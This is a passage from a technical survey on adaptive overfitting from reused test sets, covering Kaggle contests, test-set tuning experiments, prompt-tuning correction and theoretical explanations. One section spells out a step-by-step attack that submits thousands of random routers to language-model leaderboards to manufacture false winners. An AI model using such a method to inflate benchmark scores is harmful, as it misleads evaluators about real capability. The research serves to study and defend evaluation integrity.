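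Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, based on the 32 accuracy contests with known test-set sizes, though they say a reliable recommendation needs broader study. Most of the large gaps were in contests that teachers and other users set up for a class, which may get less quality control than Kaggle's prize contests.

A second reviewer objected to setting the brain contest aside. People who build such a system want it to work on new patients, so splitting the data by person is a more realistic test than a random split, which would overstate the model's performance in practice. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when the public and private data are similar but not quite from the same source, a case the meta-analysis doesn't cover.

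### Contests with other metrics

The 86 contests with other metrics had similar results. In many, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, and the average differences between public and private scores were spread around zero, with a tail of larger differences. The top tenth of submissions varied more than in the accuracy contests, but without a measure of sampling error, Roelofs and colleagues could not tell overfitting from luck.

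They found 14 contests in which the line fitted badly, and all had something unusual about the test data:

| Metric | Badly fitting contests | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6 | Splits by date or by person, public and private data in separate files, a second test set that the organizers released by mistake, extreme values only in the private part |
| MAP@K | 3 | Contestants knew which examples were private |
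| Multiclass log loss | 4 | Test data released in two stages, or one leaderboard computed on all the data |
| Log loss | 1 | Two stages with different data, and outside training data allowed |

In one of the two-stage contests, on cancer treatment, the organizers needed a second test set because a team had found the first one, with its labels, on a public website.

Together with the five accuracy contests, that makes 19 of 120 contests in which the scores disagreed badly. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that a difference between data sources may be a more pressing problem than reuse. Either problem can make a final score collapse, so a collapse alone doesn't show that years of reuse have made a test set less reliable.

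### Why contests may overfit less than benchmarks

The contests that Lemus and Marshall studied lasted 82 days on average, whereas researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues rebuilt them. The number of submissions to a contest also overstates how much any one contestant learns. The Allstate contest received about 24,500 submissions from 1,568 teams, or about 16 per team. In a yes-or-no contest of that size, a single attacker could gain about 20 points by flipping and voting with all 24,500 scores, but only about half a point with 16. Contestants do share code and ideas, so the effective number of scores per team lies somewhere in between.

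Kaggle also limits how many submissions a team can make per day. The limit wouldn't slow a research agent that scores its models on its own validation set.

Contestants know that hidden data will decide the ranking, so they have reason to distrust the public score, and many test their models on held-out training data instead. A researcher who publishes a record score on an established benchmark faces no such final test. The similarity of the submissions probably also reduces overfitting, since a thousand variations on the same model offer far fewer chances for a lucky fit than a thousand unrelated models.

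The meta-analysis also covers only classification. Contests in which entrants predict a number, such as a price or a sales figure, are harder to analyze because one extreme submission can dominate an average, and Roelofs and colleagues leave them for future work. Their evidence is therefore strong for popular classification contests with large test sets and random splits. Extending it to benchmarks depends on the image replicates, which also showed no growing overfitting.

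### Close rankings

Even a small gap can change who wins. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because many contestants have nearly equal scores and will trade places by chance alone. Lemus and Marshall found a correlation of 0.99 between public and private scores in 57 large prize contests. That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because weak submissions widen the range of scores and because it would be the same if every public score were two points too high. The eventual winner was in the public top three in about 79% of the contests.

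The winner's lead in a Kaggle contest is often smaller than the noise. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, studied eight contests on medical images. They compared the winner's lead over a submission at the edge of the top 10% with the spread of differences between public and private scores. In five contests the spread was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, scores were lower on the private test data than on the public data by more than the winner's lead. They describe this drop as overfitting, but note that a difference in the data can also cause one. Only the other two contests had a winning lead clearly larger than the noise.

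Two contestants' records from 2026 show how this affects individual choices. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes a contest in which the contestant's best submission on the private part scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the public part. Another model the contestant tested scored 0.832 on the private part and 0.856 on the public part, so choosing by public score would have picked the worse model. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, a contestant kept corrections that improved the score on a public set of 103 images. Improvements of more than about 0.01 tended to hold on the private part, and smaller ones did not. The noise was between 0.005 and 0.008, so a public gain of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70% chance of being real.

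Most teams can also score lower on the private part of the test data without having adapted much to the public part. In a contest that *KohakuRAG* (2026) analyzes, 65% of teams scored lower on the private part than on the public part, and the average change over all teams was a drop of 0.011. Teams with high public scores tended to drop more. Luck produces the same pattern, because a high public score is more likely than a low one to include good luck.

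### Later contests with large gaps

Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, calculated how far scores moved between the public and private parts of the test data in contests up to 2025. The average change was 5 to 10% of the range of public scores, and they conclude that contestants' models generalize well in most cases. The study was not peer-reviewed, and its measure is a poor guide to overfitting because it counts changes in both directions and depends on how bad the worst submission is. But its examples show what can happen when the split is not random.

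In the M5 contest, contestants predicted daily sales at Walmart for 28 days. The public scores covered one period and the private scores a later one. Sales had risen in June in earlier years, so many teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their public scores. In June 2016 the usual rise didn't come, and some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking. Teams that had relied on testing against their own held-back data rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The sales pattern had changed, but the change hurt teams that had tuned to the public score most, which is the mixture of causes the second reviewer had in mind.

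Very small test sets still cause problems. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest with separate tracks for planning and execution. Among 20 planning teams, the average score fell from 54.0 on the public set to 42.7 on the hidden one, and the public leader's score fell from 72.7 to 45.5. Among 13 execution teams, the average hardly changed, but public scores had no detectable relation to hidden ones. The leading scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the organizers scored very few tasks. The organizers chose each team's best public submission for the hidden evaluation, so some of the drop in planning is expected from selecting on a noisy score. A harder hidden set could explain the rest.

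A hidden test set also stops being fresh once scores on it are reported. ARC Prize, a visual puzzle competition, kept 100 tasks private, but by 2024 it had reported about 10,000 scores on them, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and the organizers warned of overfitting.

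## Experiments that tune on the test set deliberately

Replicate test sets and Kaggle records show overfitting only after the fact, and nobody knows exactly how the developers used the earlier scores. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately tune a model on the test set, tune the same model properly on a validation set, and compare the results.

### Choosing among 30 configurations

Many researchers tune hyperparameters on the test set, despite the textbook rule against it. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, the official ImageNet example for the machine-learning library PyTorch scores the model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The developers of the 2019 language model RoBERTa chose versions in a similar way on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported results on the same examples.

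To measure how much this inflates scores, the researchers trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. These were CIFAR-10, a simplified version of the MNIST digits called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. In RTE, a model decides whether one text follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers tested eight model designs on each benchmark and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each design:

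1. Draw a random training set from a pool of examples, and split the examples left over into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations. Each one fixes hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) and the random seed that determines the model's starting values.
3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on both sets.
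4. Find the configuration with the best validation score, $\lambda_{\text{val}}$, and the one with the best test score, $\lambda_{\text{test}}$.

The overfitting gap is the difference between the test scores of these two configurations:

$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, \text{test set}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, \text{test set}).$$

It can't be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test score of all 30. It is zero if both rules pick the same configuration.

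On average, this gap equals the adaptivity gap. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same data, so the two rules pick equally good models on average. The test set also played no part in choosing $\lambda_{\text{val}}$, so that configuration's test score is an unbiased estimate.

The next table gives the results, with gaps in percentage points averaged over the eight designs. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated gap if the 30 models were equally good and made independent mistakes.

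| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Runs with no gap | Average gap | Gap expected from 30 independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 1.13 | 3.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.80 | 4.2 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 1.28 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR-10, 116 of the 240 runs had no gap, and in 98% of those both rules picked the same configuration. Tuning on the test set gains nothing when the same configuration is best on both sets. The average gap was a quarter to a half of the gap that independent models would produce.

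### How much the gap matters

The researchers compared the gap with noise, measured as the standard deviation of a design's validation-tuned test accuracy over its 30 runs. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, the average gap was smaller than this noise in 20 of 24 cases. On RTE and CoLA, it was smaller in 15 of 16. The exception was DistilBERT, a small language model, on RTE, where the gap was 2.8 points and the noise was 2.3.

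This comparison understates the problem, because noise can raise or lower a score and averages out over repeated runs, while tuning on the test set only raises it. Suppose a researcher tunes a new method on the MRPC test set and compares it with an older method whose developers tuned on validation data. The new method starts with an advantage of more than a point, on a benchmark where the best two of the eight designs differ by only 0.3 points. The study's researchers agree that such a comparison favors the test-tuned model.

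They also report that the overfitting was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. Their criterion requires test-tuning to win clearly more than half of the runs, with a tie counting as half a win. But test-tuning can never lose, so a positive gap in about four of the 30 runs is enough to meet it.

The ranking of the designs barely changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set. It was identical on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, but the gap between them was much smaller than the noise. The best design stayed first on every benchmark. Weaker designs often gained slightly more, which narrowed the differences a little. On RTE, for example, the best design's lead over the worst shrank from 14.6 to 13.0 points.

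These rankings use averages over 30 runs, each with its own test set. A real benchmark has one test set, and most papers report only a few runs, so luck affects the order more. The experiment shows that tuning on the test set does not systematically favor the wrong design, but a particular leaderboard could still rank the wrong one first.

The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, the replicate by Recht and colleagues. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the gain from test-tuning did not carry over to fresh images. Choosing configurations by their CIFAR-10.1 scores raised the average to 86.55%. That gain of 0.4 points is more than three times the gain on the original test images. This is about as expected, since CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images and its sampling error is more than three times as large.

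The experiment covers a mild form of test-set reuse. Random search chooses all 30 configurations without looking at any scores. People who tune by hand, and search programs that learn from earlier results, could overfit more. Thirty configurations is typical for one project but far fewer than many groups try over years of research, and the researchers say their experiment doesn't capture this accumulation.

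They repeated the procedure with 100 configurations for one MNIST-1D design, and 16 of 30 runs had no gap, compared with 17 in the original experiment. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 to 10,000 examples, which makes overfitting harder, so the result doesn't show the effect of a larger budget alone.

The researchers conclude that consistent tuning on the test set may not invalidate a benchmark, and they encourage authors to report it openly. Their evidence supports this conclusion for comparisons in which everyone tunes on the same data with a similar budget.

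### Overtuning

Tuning on a validation set can also cause overfitting. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, point out that a validation score is a noisy estimate, so a search that keeps improving it may eventually stop improving the model's performance on unseen data. They call this overtuning. When they reanalyzed a large collection of results from earlier hyperparameter searches, they found that it was more common than researchers had assumed, usually mild and occasionally severe.

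This is consistent with the small average gaps in the test-tuning experiment, but an average over many runs can hide a few bad ones. Schneider and colleagues also examined how overtuning varies with the performance metric, dataset size, learning algorithm and search method. A result from image classifiers and random search may therefore not hold for other kinds of model or search.

### Many ways to be best

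The searches in both studies maximize a single score. Many leaderboards instead report several, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety and cost, and users may weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi show that this can make a test set much easier to overfit.

The Ladder limits feedback by showing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous record. With several criteria, records can become much more common, because a model that is not the best overall can still be the best for some users. Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three models and two criteria. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

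| Model, in order of submission | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Average with equal weights | Score if only criterion 2 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, model 2 beats model 1 by 0.1. Model 3 does not improve the equal-weight average, so a leaderboard that showed only this average would reveal nothing about it. But for users who care only about criterion 2, model 3 beats both earlier models by at least 0.3. A leaderboard that serves all these users has to reveal something new after every submission.

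Frontier capacity measures how long this can go on. Call a model's list of error rates its profile, $b$, and let $w$ be a set of weights that add up to 1, so that $\langle w, b\rangle$ is the weighted average error. Frontier capacity at margin $\gamma$ is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile $b_t$ has some allowed weighting $w_t$ that makes it better than every earlier one by at least $\gamma$:

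$$\langle w_t, b_s\rangle - \langle w_t, b_t\rangle \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every earlier profile } b_s.$$

The three profiles above form such a sequence for a margin of 0.1. With a single criterion and the same margin, the longest sequence has 11 profiles, because the error can fall from 1 to 0 in at most ten steps of 0.1. If there are five criteria and each user looks at only one, the limit is 51 profiles. If users can choose any weighted average, the limit grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For one simulation, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 profiles on 36 criteria, with each profile best by a fixed margin under its own weighting.

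### From log *k* to the square root of *k*

Allouah and Duchi prove that a leaderboard with a large frontier capacity is as hard to protect as a system that answers any question about the test data. An analyst can turn the leaderboard into such a system as follows:

1. She takes a long sequence of profiles, each of which is best under its own weighting by the margin $\gamma$.
2. She picks a question, such as the average of some quantity over the population.
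3. She submits a model whose error rates match the next profile, shifted slightly by an amount that depends on the answer. The shift is smaller than the margin, so the model is still the best under its weighting.
4. She requests the best score under that weighting, subtracts the part she already knows, and gets the answer to her question.

She can then use that answer to choose her next question. A leaderboard that reports accurate best scores therefore gives her accurate answers to as many adaptive questions as the frontier capacity allows. Steinke and Ullman's result that answering *k* adaptive questions takes on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ examples also applies to the leaderboard.

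Let $n_\star$ be the number of test examples needed to track the best score, to a fixed accuracy, under every weighting that users request during *k* submissions. With *d* criteria and a constant *C*, the theorem states that

$$n_\star \text{ grows like } \begin{cases} \log k & \text{if } d \text{ stays fixed,} \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \ge C\log k. \end{cases}$$

For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these are not actual test-set sizes, but they show how far apart the two rates are. The number of criteria needed to reach the higher rate grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. Between the two cases, the extra test data needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

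The $\sqrt{k}$ rate remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximately best model and gives no scores. The analyst submits two models with the same underlying profile, one whose error depends on the unknown answer and one whose error depends on a threshold she has chosen. She learns from the winner whether the answer lies above or below the threshold, and she can narrow it down by repeating this with new thresholds.

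Allouah and Duchi also designed a protection called the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a new profile only if it clearly improves the best score under some weighting, and adds noise to whatever it reveals. It has to consider every weighting, not just the one the current user requested, because a model that scores poorly under one user's weighting may be the best under another's. The Frontier Ladder achieves the log *k* rate when the number of criteria is fixed. Limiting which weightings users can request would also reduce the required test-set size, but it would prevent some users from comparing models on the tasks that matter to them.

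### Attacking four language-model leaderboards

The theorem describes the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also tried an attack on real evaluation data. They used saved results from four collections of language-model tests: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each one they set aside some examples for planning the attack and split the rest at random into a reused test set and a held-out set twice as large. They repeated the split 250 times. The attack resembles the boosting attack by Blum and Hardt and works like this:

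1. Choose two good models that tend to make different mistakes, using only the planning examples. For HELM Capabilities these were Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3.
2. Create thousands of random routers. A router is a rule that decides which of the two models answers each prompt, and here the decisions are random.
3. Submit the routers to the leaderboard, which already lists the genuine models, and note what it reveals.
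4. Build a final router that sends each prompt to the model chosen by most of the routers that looked good, and submit it.

The attacker submitted 2,048 entries to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. No language model had to run again, because the answer to each prompt came from one of two models whose results had already been recorded.

Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of restricted feedback, both based on the idea that a leaderboard should show only the best models. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard shows a router's overall score only if that score is a new record. With Pareto feedback, it shows a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

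In the table, the score gap is the largest difference, at any time during the attack, between the best displayed score and the best score on the held-out examples. The gaps listed are 90th percentiles, so the gap was smaller than the listed value in about 90% of the trials. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused test set but not on the held-out set.

| Leaderboard | Criteria | Score gap in points, Pareto | Score gap in points, single score | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
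|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out examples in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the final router built from Pareto feedback had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused test set but 5.7 on the held-out set.

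The two kinds of feedback give different results because they reveal different numbers of routers to the attacker. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed about 13,000 of the nearly 33,000 random routers, because one router is rarely worse than another on all ten criteria. Single-score feedback revealed almost none, because random mixtures of two models hardly ever beat the best genuine model overall. The final router was therefore practically random and rarely came first. On the other three leaderboards, about two routers set a record in a typical trial. Two were often enough to produce a false winner, because a record among thousands of random routers is mostly luck.

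The attack caused only part of the score gaps. LiveBench's reused test set had just 204 examples, and a score on so few examples can easily be off by two or three points by chance.

Requiring a clear improvement reduced false winners, but not enough. When Allouah and Duchi revealed a router on HELM Capabilities only if it beat all earlier submissions by more than half a point under some weighting, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and to 8.4% with single-score feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also hid real improvements, so the displayed scores became less accurate again.

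The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit this kind of feedback, but it doesn't show that developers do, because they don't build real models by submitting thousands of random routers. To learn how often ordinary development runs into the problem, Allouah and Duchi suggest finding out which comparisons developers use and checking whether the resulting gains hold up on fresh data. Until someone does this, the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle are weaker evidence about leaderboards with many criteria, because they come from cases where developers mostly followed one score.

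### Correcting the winner's score in prompt tuning

Developers can also overfit a benchmark without changing the language model. Automatic prompt tuners write many candidate instructions for a model, score each one on benchmark questions and return the best. As with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, luck inflates the winning score, an effect called the winner's curse.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated testing equally good prompts on 500 questions. With one prompt, the score was right on average. With 50, the best score was 4.3 points too high, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49% of the time.

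They argue that the number worth reporting is the expected performance of the whole tuning procedure on new questions. For a tuner with budget *B*, they write it as

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}}, \hat a(B; D))\big].$$

Here *D* is the set of questions used for tuning, $\hat a(B; D)$ is the prompt the tuner returns, and $\mu$ is that prompt's score on a new question $W^{\text{new}}$, averaged over the tuning questions, the tuner's random choices and the new question. So $\mu$ is the score a developer can expect from running the tuner and using whichever prompt it returns.

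Their correction method, SIREN, starts when the tuner has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the tuner kept.
2. Take questions that the tuner didn't use and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score the prompts on one half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.

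In each split, the method sets the weights and measures performance on separate questions, which removes most of the advantage of a lucky prompt. It also calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the weights. In the simulation with 50 prompts, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 language models, two tuners and four budgets. The winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuner. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

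Much of this difference probably does not come from luck. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's rule, which spreads the weight over the whole shortlist instead of using only the best prompt. With the settings in these experiments, prompts that score 40% and 30% get weights of about 52% and 48%, so the rule is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who uses only the best prompt should expect to do better than the rule.

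An appendix to the paper compares each method's estimate with the value it is meant to estimate. In that comparison, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's typical error was about as large, at 0.24 points. The comparison may still understate the winner's curse, because it treats each prompt's score on the available questions as its true quality, so luck on those questions doesn't count as an error.

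A stricter test used questions that neither the tuner nor SIREN had seen. Zhang and colleagues ran the complete tuning process 20 times with one model on the law questions. SIREN's estimate averaged 32.7%, while the same weighted rule scored 32.0% on the unseen questions.

SIREN's guarantees hold only while the shortlist stays frozen. If a developer sees the corrected score and goes back to tuning, the evaluation questions become part of the search, and the next score can be too high again. Zhang and colleagues leave such open-ended searches to future work.

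## Proposed reasons why measured overfitting was small

In theory, scoring models 1,000 times on the same 10,000 yes-or-no examples is enough to create an adaptivity gap of ten percentage points. The image replicates, the rebuilt SQuAD test and the large Kaggle contests suggest gaps of a few points at most, and often no detectable gap. Ordinary research must therefore differ from the worst case in some way that limits overfitting.

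Most of the proposed explanations depend on *M*, the number of different models a developer could have ended up with, depending on how the test scores turned out. The margin of error that covers all of them at once is roughly $\sqrt{\ln(M)/2n}$, where *n* is the number of test examples. If every digit of every score influences the next model, *M* is extremely large. The explanations give reasons why *M* is smaller than this suggests, or why each score reveals little about the test labels.

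### Reacting only to new records

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Researchers may do something similar on their own by building on published records and forgetting failed attempts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* lists this among the possible reasons for the lack of overfitting.

As a rough calculation, suppose a field scores 10,000 models on 50,000 images, and 50 of the models set a record. If later work depends only on which models set a record, there are about 2<sup>450</sup> possible histories, and the guaranteed margin of error is 5.6 points. If later work also depends on the record scores, published to a tenth of a point, the margin rises to about eight points. If it could depend on every model's score down to the last image, the margin would exceed 100 points and guarantee nothing.

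Nobody has measured how closely human researchers follow this pattern. The nearest test used AI research agents. Bertran and colleagues told the agents only whether each model had set a new record, and the agents still found models as good as those they found when they saw full scores.

The explanation does not hold when researchers learn from unsuccessful attempts. They often remove one component of a model and measure how far the score falls, which gives them information they would not get from the Ladder. The explanation is also weaker when a leaderboard reports several criteria, because records then become common.

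### Models that make the same mistakes

The flip-and-vote attack works because its random lists are right on different examples, so a majority vote combines their small chance gains. If nearly all the lists were right on the same examples, the vote would gain almost nothing. Real models may be closer to this case, since researchers train them on the same data with similar methods.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measures the similarity of two models as the share of test examples on which both are right or both are wrong. Two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that made their mistakes independently would have a similarity of

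$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2).$$

The researchers calculated the similarity of all 2,145 pairs among the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected for their replication. The average was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models' mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Similar models tend to get the same test examples right and wrong, so chance moves their scores up or down together. If two equally accurate models have similarity *η*, the probability that both are right or both are wrong on an example, the typical difference between their scores on *n* examples is $\sqrt{(1-\eta)/n}$. For two models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, that is 0.17 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images, compared with 0.27 points if their mistakes were independent. Picking the one with the higher score therefore inflates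 the score less.

The formal result replaces a large collection of *k* models with a smaller set of representatives. Let $N_\eta$ be the number of representatives needed so that every model has similarity of at least *η* with one that is no more accurate than it and one that is no less accurate. If the researchers chose all the models before seeing any scores, the chance that some score is off by at least *ε* is no more than

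$$2N_\eta\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2} + 2k\, e^{-\frac{n\varepsilon}{4}\log\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{4(1-\eta)}\right)}.$$

The first term covers the chance that a representative's test score is far from its true accuracy. The second covers the chance that a model's gap between test score and true accuracy differs a lot from its representative's, which becomes very unlikely as *η* approaches 1. In the simplest case, where one model can represent all the others, the number of models that researchers can safely score grows in proportion to $1/(1-\eta)$, so halving the share of examples on which models differ doubles that number.

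At ImageNet's size, the formula is too loose to be useful, so the researchers calculated the probabilities numerically. The table shows how many models they could score on ImageNet with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's population accuracy. The first row uses the simple formula for models designed in advance, and the other rows assume an accuracy of 75.6%.

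| Method of calculation | Models |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, any accuracy | about 550 |
| Exact calculation, ignoring similarity | 257,397 |
| Exact calculation with similarity 0.85 | about a million |
| The same, if models make independent mistakes on hard images | about 100 million |

Similarity between models allows four times as many to be tested with the same margin of error. If the number of models stays the same, similarity narrows a one-point margin by only about a twentieth, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

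The last row assumes that some images are so easy that every model gets them right, and that the models err independently on the rest. At an accuracy of 75.6% and a similarity of 0.85, about 65% of the images would have to be easy. Only 27.8% were classified correctly by all 66 models, partly because the collection includes weak models such as AlexNet. The researchers acknowledge that models don't err independently on the remaining images, but expect this to make the true number of models even larger.

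The guarantee for adaptive use is much weaker because it has to cover every model an analyst might have built after any possible sequence of scores, not just the models she built. For 100 adaptive scores on 50,000 examples, the bound falls from about 29 points to about nine if every possible model is at least 98.5% similar to one of a modest set of representatives. For 10,000 scores, a comparable improvement would require practically identical models. Nobody has measured how similar the possible models are.

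The researchers measured the similarity of models from two automatic searches on CIFAR-10. In one, they trained 320 networks with randomly chosen settings, and the models were again much more similar than they would be if their mistakes were independent. The other used DARTS, a program that searches for good network designs, using earlier results as a guide. Twenty of its designs, chosen at random, had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with about 93.8% if their mistakes were independent. Because of this similarity, about ten times as many models could be tested safely, and about twelve times as many for the 20 designs that the program scored highest.

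Similarity between models doesn't prevent progress, since two models with a similarity of 85% can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. It also doesn't correct for luck that all the models share, such as slightly easy test images.

The explanation fails for comparisons between very different models and for combinations of models that make different mistakes. Allouah and Duchi's attack on language-model leaderboards began by choosing two such models. The measurements also cover only image classifiers, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for other tasks and why the models are so similar. The experiment that tuned models on the test set gives some indirect evidence that the explanation also applies to text. On its three language tasks, the overfitting gap was less than half of what 30 independent models would produce, though real differences in quality between the models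 would also have reduced it.

### More classes make guesses less informative

A score reveals less about the test labels when each example has many possible labels. With two classes, knowing that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, while with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. Scores of random guesses also vary less. On 50,000 examples, random guessing between two classes gets about 25,000 right, with a standard deviation of about 112. With 1,000 classes, it gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of about seven, so guesses that score well by luck can contribute little to overfitting.

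*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* analyzes an attacker who knows nothing about the labels in advance, so that every one of the *m* classes is equally likely for each example. After *k* scores on *n* examples, no attack can raise the score above the level of random guessing by more than the order of

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{nm}},\ \frac{k\log n}{n}\right\}.$$

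When *k* is below about *n*/*m*, the first expression is larger, and the number of scores an attacker needs for a given gain is proportional to *m*, up to constant factors. Going from two classes to ten thus requires about five times as many scores, more than one might expect given that the information in a label grows only with the logarithm of *m*. Once *k* exceeds *n*/*m*, which for ImageNet happens after about 50 scores, the bound no longer depends on the number of classes.

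The paper also gives an attack that combines the submitted lists in a vote weighted by their scores. Its gain is on the order of $\sqrt{k/(nm^2)}$, which is less than the bound allows. The researchers suspect that this is the best rate for any attack that handles each example separately. If so, such attacks would need about 25 times as many scores with ten classes as with two for the same gain. Another attack gains more by working out some of the test labels exactly, but it needs the unlabeled examples and is not practical to compute in general.

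Simulations confirmed that attackers without prior knowledge gain less as the number of classes grows. On the real ImageNet test set, the researchers gave the attacker a standard model with about 75% accuracy and tried three ways of using it:

- Using the model's confidence in each class to weight the guesses helped only slightly.
- Attacking only the images about which the model was least confident helped a little more.
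- Guessing only between the classes that the model ranked highest for each image worked best.

The last method reduces a problem with 1,000 classes to one with two by using two candidates per image. The best attack overfitted by about three points with 5,000 scores. The flip-and-vote attack would gain about ten points on a yes-or-no test set of the same size.

The protection from having many possible answers therefore depends on how many remain plausible after the attacker has used everything she knows. Allouah and Duchi's attack similarly narrowed the possible answers by choosing between two models' answers to each prompt. Benchmarks that ask for yes-or-no labels also lack this protection.

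A large number of classes can't fully explain why measured overfitting was small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 55 of the 120 Kaggle contests used metrics for yes-or-no labels, and most of those 55 showed no large gap. The image replicates also showed no evidence that reuse caused more overfitting on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on ImageNet.

### Analysts who discount some of the results

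The worst-case analyst remembers every score exactly and uses all of them. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study analysts with a more limited use of the past. They describe an analyst by her memory $h_t$, which changes with each new score, and by a rule for choosing the next question from that memory:

$$h_t = \psi_t(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = f_t(h_t).$$

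Here $a_{t-1}$ is the latest score and $q_t$ is the next question, such as the accuracy of a new model. Zrnic and Hardt then place two opposite limits on how the memory can change.

A progressive analyst gives more weight to recent results. If two such analysts have different memories and receive the same score, the difference between their memories shrinks by a factor *λ* below 1:

$$\lVert \psi_t(h,a) - \psi_t(h',a)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

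With *λ* = 0.9, the influence of a score falls below 0.003% of its original size after 100 more scores. The proof also assumes that the memory has limited precision, as a computer's does. Old scores then disappear from it completely, and only the latest *K* can affect the next question. For questions with a single number as the answer, the error after *t* questions is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log t}{n}},$$

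where *K* depends on *λ* and on the precision of the memory, but not on *t*.

Suppose a score can change the memory by at most one unit and the memory is kept to three decimal places. Then *K* is about 12 for *λ* = 0.5 and about 88 for *λ* = 0.9. With 50,000 test examples, the proof's bound is about four points for *λ* = 0.5 and ten points for *λ* = 0.9, even after a million scores. As *λ* approaches 1, the analyst forgets less and the bound approaches the worst case. The guarantee needs no added noise, so it would apply to an ordinary leaderboard.

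A conservative analyst gives less weight to each new score, until new scores no longer change her decisions. Her error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions she asks of the data, but the proof requires adding noise to the scores, which real benchmarks don't do. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, behaves like a conservative analyst when its steps shrink over time. Zrnic and Hardt offer this as a reason why it overfits less than expected for a method that reuses the same data so often.

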